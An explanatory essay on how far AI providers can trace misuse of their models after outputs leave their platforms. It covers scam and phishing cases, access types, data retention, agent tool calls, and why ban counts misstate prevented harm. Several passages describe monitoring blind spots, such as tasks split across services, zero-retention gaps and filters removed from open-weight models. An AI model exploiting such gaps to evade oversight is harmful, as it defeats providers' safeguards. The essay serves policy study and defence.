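# What AI providers can know about misuse outside their platforms, and how far prevented harm can be measured

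## What a provider sees, and where its view ends

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives people access to it. OpenAI provides ChatGPT, for example, and Anthropic provides Claude. People reach these models through the provider's platform, meaning the services on which the company can see and control use. The platform usually includes a chat app and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Most people use these services for ordinary purposes, but a few misuse them, which means deliberately using a model to cause harm or break the law. Providers maintain safeguards to stop this misuse.

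A provider is well placed to see what goes into its model and what comes out, but any harm nearly always happens elsewhere, such as on a stranger's phone or in a company's network. The provider has a poor view of downstream use, which is whatever people do with an output after it leaves the platform. This raises the questions of whether anyone can trace misuse to its result off the platform and whether anyone can measure the harm that a safeguard prevents. Prevented harm is the expected harm without the safeguard minus the expected harm with it, so measuring it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard.

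### A scam message, from request to loss

Scams make a good first example because the steps are simple and OpenAI has described a real case in some detail. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) concerns a network, probably based in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts and then pressed them to hand over money. The scheme ran roughly like this:

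1. Request. Someone in the network asks ChatGPT for a short recruitment message. OpenAI can see this.
2. Output. ChatGPT returns the message. OpenAI can see this as well.
3. Copying. The user takes the text out of the chat and puts it into another program. OpenAI cannot see where it goes.
4. Sending. The network texts the message to an apparently random set of British mobile numbers. OpenAI cannot see this.
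5. Reply. An interested recipient writes back on WhatsApp, and the network passes that person on to a "mentor" on Telegram. OpenAI cannot see these conversations unless a scammer brings them back into ChatGPT.
6. Loss. A Telegram message tells the recipient to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and transfer it to an unnamed merchant. OpenAI cannot see whether the recipient pays.

OpenAI could describe the text message and what followed partly because, by luck, one of the random phone numbers belonged to one of its investigators. The screenshots of the later steps came from people's phones, and chat logs would not have contained them.

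A provider does sometimes see a little of what happens after the output leaves its platform. The Wrong Number network used ChatGPT mostly for translation, turning incoming messages into Chinese and its own answers back into English, Swahili or whatever language the target wrote in, so parts of its conversations with victims passed through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes other scammers who pasted in messages they had apparently received from their targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as a fake investment expert. But the provider sees such messages only when the scammer wants the model's help. The opening messages that Wrong Number sent on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were stock text, suitable for any recipient, and the network didn't need a model to send them.

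Meta (2025), which owns WhatsApp, has warned that scammers often move people between many services so that each one sees only part of the scam. An AI provider tends to see the middle of an operation. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that hostile users mostly turned to the company's models after obtaining internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before releasing finished posts or malware. Email and internet companies therefore see the preparations, and social media companies see the published result. Reconstructing a whole case requires combining their records with the AI provider's.

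### The misuse chain

The practice of dividing misuse into stages and asking who can act at each owes much to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which describes a "Misuse Chain". The first stage is capabilities. A scammer needs access to a model, but also things that have little to do with AI, such as a list of phone numbers and a way to take payment. The second stage is the harm, which reaches people by some route, such as a message that somebody reads and believes. The last is the response, such as when a court punishes the scammer, a company refunds the victim or officials change a rule.

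Each stage offers different ways to intervene. A provider can restrict the capability by refusing to write the message. An email service can reduce the harm by filtering the message out before anyone reads it. The response stage can also change behaviour, including that of companies that did nothing wrong. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an American law that limits a cardholder's losses from unauthorised charges, which gives banks a reason to spend money on security.

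Nearly everything a provider does on its own platform belongs to the capabilities stage. Anderljung and Hazell considered measures at this stage blunt because they come so long before the harm. Someone who intervenes later can consider more facts, including what a person made with the model and how they used it. Anderljung and Hazell still favoured restricting capabilities where later measures do not work well enough, where the possible harm is large, or where a restriction would barely affect legitimate users.

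To weigh such a restriction they proposed a formula for what they called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In words, it multiplies four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The larger the product of the ratios, the stronger the case for stepping in. (One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the equation fits the argument.) Suppose a filter catches 60% of scam requests and wrongly blocks 2% of honest ones. The third ratio is then 60 to 2, or 30, but the product could still be small if scams are rare among the requests and each does little damage.

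A provider can count from its own records how many requests a filter blocked, but the formula also requires the average harm of a misuse and the amount by which a block reduces that harm. Both depend on what happens after the output leaves the provider's platform. The number of misuses is also uncertain, because the provider cannot determine a request's purpose from the request alone.

Some measures at the capabilities stage are meant to help people further down the chain. A provider can add a statistical pattern, called a watermark, to its model's text so that a detector can recognise the text later. It can also keep a database of outputs and compare them with text found online. Anderljung and Hazell noted that a second model can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text, and that a database raises privacy concerns and sometimes matches the wrong text.

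### The main safeguards

Providers combine several safeguards. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes most of them for policymakers. In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers to irresponsible requests, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to decline dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that look for forbidden requests (input filters) or forbidden content in the model's answers (output filters).

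Usage policies list what users may not do with a model, and they bind users legally through the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, including bans on fraud and plagiarism. A policy gives the company the right to limit a user's access or close the account (an account ban), but it does not itself block requests.

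Monitoring means checking traffic for misuse, usually with automated systems that flag suspicious activity and staff who review some of the flags. It can lead to a warning or a ban, and it can show the provider where its other safeguards are failing.

Refusal training stays with the model, although a user with the model's files can undo it. The other safeguards need an intermediary between the user and the model. How the user gets access determines whether the provider is that intermediary and how much it can see.

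### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the provider can see | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chat app | The account, the times of use, the requests and the answers, across many conversations | What the user does with an answer elsewhere |
| Its API, behind another company's product | The requests and answers that pass through the API, and which company sent them | Usually who the end user is, and what the product does with the answer |
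| Business contracts under which it keeps no conversations | Each exchange while the model processes it, and safety flags afterwards | Past conversations, with a few exceptions, and therefore most patterns across them |
| Open-weight models that people run themselves | Nothing, as a rule | The user, the requests and the answers |

The chat app gives a provider the fullest view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a case the company named "Peer Review", in which a group of ChatGPT accounts worked on a tool for watching social media and reporting on protests to the Chinese security services. Investigators concluded that the operators were probably in China. The operators wrote their requests in Chinese and kept mainland business hours, and the volume and variety of the requests suggested that people were typing them by hand. One account seemed to have several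 operators. The investigators saw the group debug code for the tool, but they could not tell whether, how or where anyone had used the code.

With an API, another company's software comes between the provider and the person typing. If a shop builds a customer service assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI deals with the shop and may know nothing about its customers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, which can include the requests and answers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user without giving a name or email address. OpenAI can use an identifier to block one person who keeps asking for dangerous biological information, whereas a business that sends no identifiers risks losing access for all its users.

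When a cloud company sells access to another company's model, the developer may see less of how customers use it than the cloud company does. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company handles the customer's data instead of Anthropic on Amazon's Bedrock service and on the version that Google manages.

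Providers offer "zero data retention" to businesses such as banks and hospitals, which handle information they cannot easily leave with a supplier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company will not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing. OpenAI's safety systems still check each exchange as it happens, but without a stored record they cannot connect it to earlier ones. This makes it much harder to spot a person who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

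Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review and report. Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks under these contracts and may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.

Providers have recently changed these terms for their most capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and its *Covered Models* extends the rule to their successors. Anthropic's stated reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) contrasts this requirement with OpenAI's plan to do without retained data.

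The two companies have since moved towards similar designs, in which the customer can store the conversations and automated systems search them for patterns. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected problem, but not the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends its flags to the customer, whose staff then investigate. Anthropic has also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention during the changeover. These designs restore automated checks across conversations, but the customer's security team knows more about a suspicious case than the provider does.

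Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. Many of their developers publish usage policies, but as Klyman points out, they have few ways to monitor use when people run the model on their own machines or rent it from another company. Filters are little help either, because users can often switch them off by changing a few lines of code, as Clifford notes.

The Peer Review operators seem to have relied on this kind of access. OpenAI saw their code because they asked ChatGPT to help debug it. The code mostly referred to a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, running through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. If the operators ever ran the tool, its requests would presumably have gone to their own copy of Llama, where neither OpenAI nor Meta could see them.

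## Why a conversation does not show how its output will be used

When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer does not see the conversation. Even a provider with a complete record of a conversation may not know how the output will be used, because the same text often suits several purposes and the record ends before the user acts on it. Four features of ordinary AI use produce this gap in knowledge, and some are easier to remedy than others.

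### One email, two purposes

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the argument with a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Their example tells an employee that a project deadline is close and asks them to click a link or open an attachment. A real colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the web page behind the link or the attached file, and the model that writes the email receives neither. They conclude that a model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Marketing departments, which also send persuasive messages with links, would then lose a useful tool.

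A little probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests for such an email comes from a scammer. Bayes' rule gives the odds of misuse once the provider has read a request:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a scammer writes this request ÷ chance that an honest user writes it)

If scammers and honest users write the same request, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999. Closer reading or a more capable model would not help, because the text does not show who is a scammer. In practice the ratio is seldom exactly 1. If scammers were 50 times as likely as honest users to choose a certain wording, the odds would rise to 50 to 999, but about 95% of the people who used that wording would still be honest.

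The same reasoning applies even when every sentence the model writes is true. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a model that refuses all requests for false information. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

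*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) accepts that giving a model extensive access to users' personal information would make their intentions easier to judge. But it also says this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have only the access it needs, and would create a new store of personal data for thieves to steal. Users could therefore be less safe, as well as losing privacy.

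Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks reach their targets. For phishing, that means email scanners, lists of dangerous web addresses, browser protections and training for recipients. An email scanner can examine the link, which the model never received. They grant that refusal training still makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers.

The email example does not fully support this inference. It shows why a refusal will often miss phishing, but not that a scanner will catch it. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, describes a campaign that got past AI-based email security on a large scale. It gives the number of emails that got through but not the number the scanners stopped, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Still,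 it is a reason not to assume that downstream filters are reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that AI-assisted cyberattacks put poorly defended bodies such as schools and hospitals at real risk.

Much of the evidence of misuse appears after the output leaves the AI provider's platform. For example, a company that runs an email scanner can see that a message carried a link to a fake login page, but the AI provider that supplied the wording usually cannot.

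### Divided tasks and other companies' products

A person can also split a task across several services so that no provider has all of it, and some real operations have used several models. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that the separate tasks in an attack may all be harmless, with the harm coming from their combination. The attacker keeps the plan that connects them, so even a provider that kept every conversation would have only its own part of the task.

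Even when nobody is trying to hide anything, a business that builds a product on a provider's API may add its own instructions to each request, combine the model's answer with other data, or pass it to a second program before any person reads it. The provider sees the model's answer, which may be a small part of what the end user receives.

Some businesses go further and change the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, for instance by training it on more examples or building software around it that extends what it can do. These developers range from individuals to large corporations and work in many countries. Williams and colleagues argue that the original developer is unlikely to be able to predict or mitigate the risks of every modification. The downstream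 developer knows the product better but may not know enough about the underlying model to identify the risks. As a result, no single company may understand both the model and its use. The paper is a policy analysis, and these claims are judgements rather than measurements.

When customers use a model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, its developer may see almost nothing of how they use it. According to *Data protection*, part of the documentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that only AWS operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' requests or the model's answers.

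According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS normally keeps all requests and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on them, and its staff may review what the checks flag. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, it keeps only flagged traffic. It passes none of this material to the developers. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, and that AWS does the review itself. Anthropic can thus require someone to look for misuse of its model without seeing the conversations.

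AWS faces the same uncertainty about purpose. When its systems detect a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask how they are using the service, which suggests that the stored conversations do not always answer that question.

### What happens after the answer

A user can copy an answer, translate it, rewrite it, or read it and close the window. They can put code into a larger program or text into a letter, or use an idea without repeating any wording that a detector could match. None of these actions sends a message back to the provider.

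Anthropic met this limit when studying ordinary, honest use. Its earlier tool for analysing patterns in conversations covered only what happened inside the chat (Anthropic, 2025). To learn what people did with Claude's outputs, the company had to ask them. It used Anthropic Interviewer, an AI system that conducts interviews, to interview 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative jobs.

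In interviews with the general workforce, 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaboration and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks looked like collaboration and 49% like automation. Anthropic suggested that people may revise the model's work after the chat ends, so a task that looks fully automated in the log may have produced only a first draft. It also suggested that the interviewees may have differed from Claude's usual users, used other companies' models for some tasks, or misjudged their own habits. Neither the logs nor the comparison with the interviews can therefore show how much revision happens off the platform.

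Asking users what they did with the output is also a poor way to study misuse. A fraudster has every reason to decline the interview or lie in it, even if a novelist would happily explain how they used a paragraph.

### Evidence from people who monitor AI systems

The case so far relies mostly on reasoning from examples. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues collected the views of people who work on monitoring.

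Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 26 specialists from companies, universities and civil society, another was for 33 federal employees, and the third was for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. They put the number of outside experts at about 200, although the three attendance figures add up to 216 and an appendix gives a total of over 250. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into themes.

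Several of the themes match the theoretical case:

- **Third-party applications.** Attendees described poor visibility into how outside applications use a model's inputs and outputs. The literature adds that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer does not learn how others use its model unless a company that deploys it monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on.
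- **Intent.** Usage monitoring gives a limited understanding of what users want. Here Rao and colleagues cite Anthropic's own paper on Clio, its tool for analysing conversations, which acknowledges that the tool cannot settle what a user intended by a request.
- **Broken rules.** According to attendees, many organisations don't check whether people have retrained a model to produce child sexual abuse material or for other forbidden purposes.
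- **Open-weight models.** Attendees called these harder to monitor and impossible to withdraw once released.

This is useful evidence that people in the field know about the difficulty, but weaker evidence of its size. The organisers asked for gaps, barriers and open questions, so they were bound to collect problems, and they did not measure how often a provider fails to learn the outcome of a case. Nobody recorded the workshops, and the anonymous quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people identified themselves as academic researchers and about 24 as working for companies that supply computing power or host models, though people could choose more than one role. One attendee who could not see what third-party applications would do with "our data" sounds more like a customer worried about a supplier than a provider trying to trace misuse.

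The study also suggests that part of the gap comes from choices companies could change. Attendees complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A company that deploys a model could tell the developer more, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts. An organisation that never checks for forbidden uses could start checking. Both changes would help where third-party products or cloud services separate a provider from its users, though neither would reveal the purpose of an ordinary email.

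### Requests that are dangerous whatever the purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are objectionable regardless of what anyone does with them. Their main example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they also mention copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A provider does not need to know a user's plans to refuse these requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor once included intimate images of people who had not consented on this list. A reader pointed out that the example didn't belong there. A model cannot tell whether the person in an image consented, so it can reliably refuse the abusive requests only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but still thought it worthwhile to refuse them all, because society loses much less when models refuse to produce nudes than when they refuse to write emails.

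That correction separates two claims that the phishing example combines. The first is that a provider often cannot tell a harmful request from an honest one. The second is that the main defences should therefore lie elsewhere. The second claim can be wrong even where the first is right. If a type of request could lead to very great harm and few honest people need the answer, a provider may reasonably refuse everyone. Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff formula follows the same logic.

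Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this conclusion for biological weapons. They argue that most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern general biology, and that the hardest steps take place in a laboratory. This is persuasive about general questions, but much less so about the few that have hardly any innocent use. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, takes the more moderate position that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. O'Keefe's position seems right for the most dangerous requests.

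The exception reduces what a provider needs to know before it acts, but adds much less to what it knows afterwards. If a model produces abuse material, the provider can establish from its own records that a serious harm occurred on its platform, but it cannot see whether the user shared the material. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the records contain the refusal but not what the user did next.

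### When users state their intentions

People sometimes explain what they want an output for. Someone who asks for a message that will get an elderly relative to reveal a bank password has stated the intended use, which was missing from the phishing example. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then far above 1, because few honest users would write that request.

There are still a few legitimate reasons for such a request. A bank may want a realistic example for staff training, and a novelist may want one for a character. A careful criminal can also leave out the purpose or invent a respectable one. Statements of intent are therefore most useful against people who are careless or see no need to hide, and a provider that relies on them will know more about those people than about those who hide their purpose.

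Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a provider can identify malicious use more easily by reviewing an account afterwards than by judging each request as it arrives. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and a human analyst can take time over them. The analyst may also be able to compare them with an attack that has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign whose posts match the model's outputs. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor saw little reliable evidence on how well such reviews worked, because developers disclosed so little about them.

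This substantial concession means that dual use is a strong argument about one email but a weaker one about an account that has spent three months writing to strangers about investments. But the best evidence in their example, the published campaign, comes from outside the conversation. Without it, even a clear statement of intent is evidence only of a plan, which the user may have abandoned or tried without getting any replies.

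### Agents that act through the provider's systems

AI agents are the most important exception to the claim that providers receive no information about what happens to a model's output. An agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model writes an instruction, known as a tool call, and software on the customer's side carries it out. The software usually returns a result so that the model can choose its next step. If an agent sends a fraudulent email, the instruction to send it passes through the provider's systems, and perhaps a confirmation does too.

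Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates how much a provider can see when a model uses tools. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one using the surrounding context. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Other groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and trading cryptocurrency. In a plain chat, a provider would see at most a request for help with such actions.

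This view still had large gaps. Anthropic could not reliably link API requests from the same session, so it had to study each request on its own and could not follow a customer's agent from start to finish. It could not determine whether anyone had executed the trades that Claude ordered. It believed that many of the apparent data thefts were tests, which would have had no victims. The method also left out tasks that only a few customers performed, which is sensible for a study of general use but could easily exclude rare and serious misuse.

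Anthropic can see more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, than on the API because it controls the product as well as the model, so it can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. This suggests that much of what it can't see on the API is hidden by how companies build and connect their products, and that better ways of linking requests could reveal more. However, Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

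A conversation shows much more about how output is used when an AI agent carries out the harmful act through a tool call. The provider may then have a record of the act, which is much stronger evidence than a draft. That record usually doesn't show the effect on the victim. An email program can confirm that it sent a message, but not that the recipient believed it. A tool that copies a stolen file can report success, but the damage may come weeks later, when somebody else uses the contents. The provider learns of these effects only if evidence of them reaches the agent, for example because the agent also reads the victim's replies. Even a bank's confirmation that a payment went through would not show whether the bank later refunded it.

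## Why counts of blocked requests do not measure harm prevented

A provider that cannot trace what its outputs lead to can still count what it stopped. Companies publish such counts, usually as the number of accounts they have banned. These counts show only how often a safeguard was triggered, though readers may take them as a measure of harm prevented.

### The definition, and the world nobody observes

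Prevented harm is a sum over all attempts at misuse:

harm prevented = sum over attempts of [severity × (probability of harm without the safeguard − probability of harm with it)]

Suppose a scam message has a 10% chance of bringing in $2,000. The model refuses to write it, but the scammer may get it written elsewhere, so the chance falls only to 7%. The refusal prevents an expected loss of 3% of $2,000, or $60.

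Measuring prevented harm requires comparing what happened after a refusal with what would have happened without it, and a provider can observe only the first. If a model refuses to help with a scam and nobody loses money, the refusal may have protected a victim, or the scam might have failed anyway. Even a provider that could track everything scammers did after a refusal would not know which of these was true.

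Researchers usually get around this by comparing groups. A provider could in principle switch a filter off for a random half of its users and see how much more harm that half caused. This would be indefensible for serious misuse, and the provider would still need a way to learn about the harm. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, avoid the ethical problem by using harmless stand-in tasks, but they cover only part of the formula.

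Another approach is to estimate the missing terms. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a model of risk from novices attempting large-scale harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI assistant, a world with an unprotected assistant and a world with a protected one. The harm that safeguards prevent is the difference between the last two. (Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the difference between the protected assistant and no assistant, which is the risk that the product still adds.)

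In this model, safeguards delay users. Suppose a user needs answers to 100 requests and can make ten a day. Without safeguards, the user finishes on day 10. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the user reaches the same chance of success on day 30. The safeguards prevent a lot of harm if most such users give up after three weeks, and much less if they would persist for a year.

A developer can measure the 20 days by paying skilled people to break the safeguards. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems fair. Still, the model makes its guesses explicit, and it does not use a count of blocked requests.

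### What a rise in bans can mean

The number of blocked requests is a poor measure even of attempted misuse. If someone tries 30 wordings of the same request and all are blocked, the count rises by 30 for a single attempt. Counts of banned accounts have a similar problem, because one person can open many accounts.

The number of bans also depends on several things at once:

accounts banned = (misusing accounts × share caught) + (innocent accounts × share wrongly caught)

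Leaving innocent accounts aside, if 50,000 accounts are misusing a model and the provider catches 40% of them, it bans 20,000 and misses 30,000. The next year it publishes a figure of 40,000 bans, which could have different causes. If misuse has doubled, the provider now misses 60,000 accounts. If detection has improved to 80%, it misses only 10,000. If the provider has widened its rules to cover another 20,000 accounts that it used to allow, it still misses the original 30,000.

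Changes in Anthropic's ban counts are hard to interpret. The company reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, and gave no reason for the increase.

Misuse may have grown, but the stated grounds for a ban have also widened. The earlier pages listed only the company's usage policy, while the latest also lists its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country breaks a rule but may not intend any harm. Better detection and more users could also have contributed.

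How strictly a provider enforces its rules is partly a business decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that customers who broke the company's rules supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions on such customers could slow its growth. A provider in that position can raise or lower its ban count by changing its enforcement, even if its users are trying to do the same things as before.

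Appeals give limited evidence of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 and reversed 42,000, or about 11%. The increase could reflect more wrongful bans or more lenient review. The 11% rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million banned accounts, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and people who appeal probably differ from those who don't.

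### One count, three amounts of harm

Suppose a provider blocks 1,000 scam attempts, and a successful scam costs its victim $2,000 on average. The provider still can't calculate how much harm it prevented, because it doesn't know how many of the attempts would have succeeded or how many of the blocked scammers did equally well with another tool.

| Attempts blocked | Would have succeeded | Do equally well elsewhere | Harm prevented |
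|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 70% | $60,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | $320,000 |

In the first row, the 1,000 attempts would have cost victims $200,000 without the safeguard. Since 70% of the scammers move elsewhere and do just as well, victims still lose $140,000, and the safeguard prevents the other $60,000 in losses. The largest result in the table is 320 times the smallest, although the provider reports 1,000 blocked attempts in every row.

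Even the right percentages would not be enough to calculate the harm prevented, because it also depends on which scammers give up. The first row assumes that those who move to another tool are no better at scamming than those who give up. Of the 1,000 attempts, 100 would have succeeded and 700 move elsewhere. The safeguard prevents nothing if all 100 successes would have come from people who move, and the full $200,000 if they would all have come from people who give up. Professional scammers are probably more likely both to succeed and to know another tool, so the true figure would tend to fall below $60,000.

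The replacement tool may also be better or worse than the original. If the scammers who move are only half as successful with it, the prevented losses in the first row rise from $60,000 to $130,000. If the new tool has no filters and makes them one and a half times as successful, they cause $210,000 of losses, $10,000 more than if the provider had not blocked them. Criminologists call a shift to more harmful crime "malign displacement". Such a result would be unusual, but the provider could not rule it out from its count of blocked requests.

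### Deterrence and delay

Some people never try to misuse a model because they expect the provider to stop or catch them. This deterrence prevents harm without producing a blocked request, and it can lower the count.

Take the first row of the table again, and suppose that news of arrests persuades 400 of the 1,000 scammers to give up scamming altogether. The provider now blocks only 600 attempts. Those blocks prevent $36,000 of losses, and the 400 abandoned attempts prevent another $80,000. The count has fallen by 40% while the harm prevented has nearly doubled, to $116,000. (The arrests deserve some of the credit, of course.)

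The answer changes if the 400 have only learned to avoid this provider. If 70% of them do equally well elsewhere, as with the scammers the provider blocked, the total goes back to $60,000. The provider cannot tell from its own platform whether people who stay away have also decided against the crime. The model by Clymer and colleagues also leaves out deterrence, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts each year.

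Harm prevented by delay is easier to overlook. If a scammer who defrauds one person of $2,000 a week needs three weeks to set up a new tool, he causes $6,000 less harm, unless he makes up for the lost time later. He would appear in the table as someone who moved and did equally well, so the harm prevented would be counted as zero. Delay can matter even more in computer security, where three weeks may be long enough for a software company to fix the flaw an attacker hoped to use.

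### Do blocked people simply go elsewhere?

The obvious objection to safeguards of this kind is that a blocked user can open another chatbot within a minute. If every blocked user did so and succeeded, the third column of the table would be 100% and the last column zero. Criminologists have spent decades testing an older version of this objection, that better locks on one street only move burglary to the next.

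Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave 572 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. The opposite, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%, where crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not cover.

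The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

| What may change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement. It does not directly measure the share of offenders who moved, so it should not be used in the scam example. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends using the percentages only as a general guide.

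Thirteen of the studies are a better guide to how much crime moves, because they had enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented. The European Crime Prevention Network reaches a similar view in *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) and expects many offenders to give up when they lose an easy target.

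In one of the Center's examples, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. In another, police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, and many of the women left the trade because it had stopped being an easy way to earn money.

For AI, though, the overall balance between displacement and diffusion is a little too optimistic, because it depends on the 272 checks of place, where diffusion was much more common. In the other 300 checks combined, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%. A person who leaves one chatbot for another changes tactics rather than place, and the review had just 49 checks of tactics.

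The Center also warns that researchers may miss displacement entirely when offenders move to a place without data or to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The studies may therefore have missed the kind of move that matters most for online misuse.

### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell the attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need very little skill. When the police close a booter, its customers lose a convenient online tool and can look for another.

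*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated how such police actions had changed the number of attacks. It used weekly data from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attackers unknowingly use to amplify their traffic. The decoys recorded the victims' addresses, so the researchers did not have to rely on the booters for information. As a check, the researchers collected the running totals that booters advertise on their websites, and found large drops at the same times.

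The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates from past data what would have happened without the intervention. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly attack totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth, the time of year and the changing date of Easter, since attacks rise in the school holidays. The model gave the number of attacks to expect in an ordinary week, and the researchers measured how far the actual number fell below it.

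| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent in ordinary weeks of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

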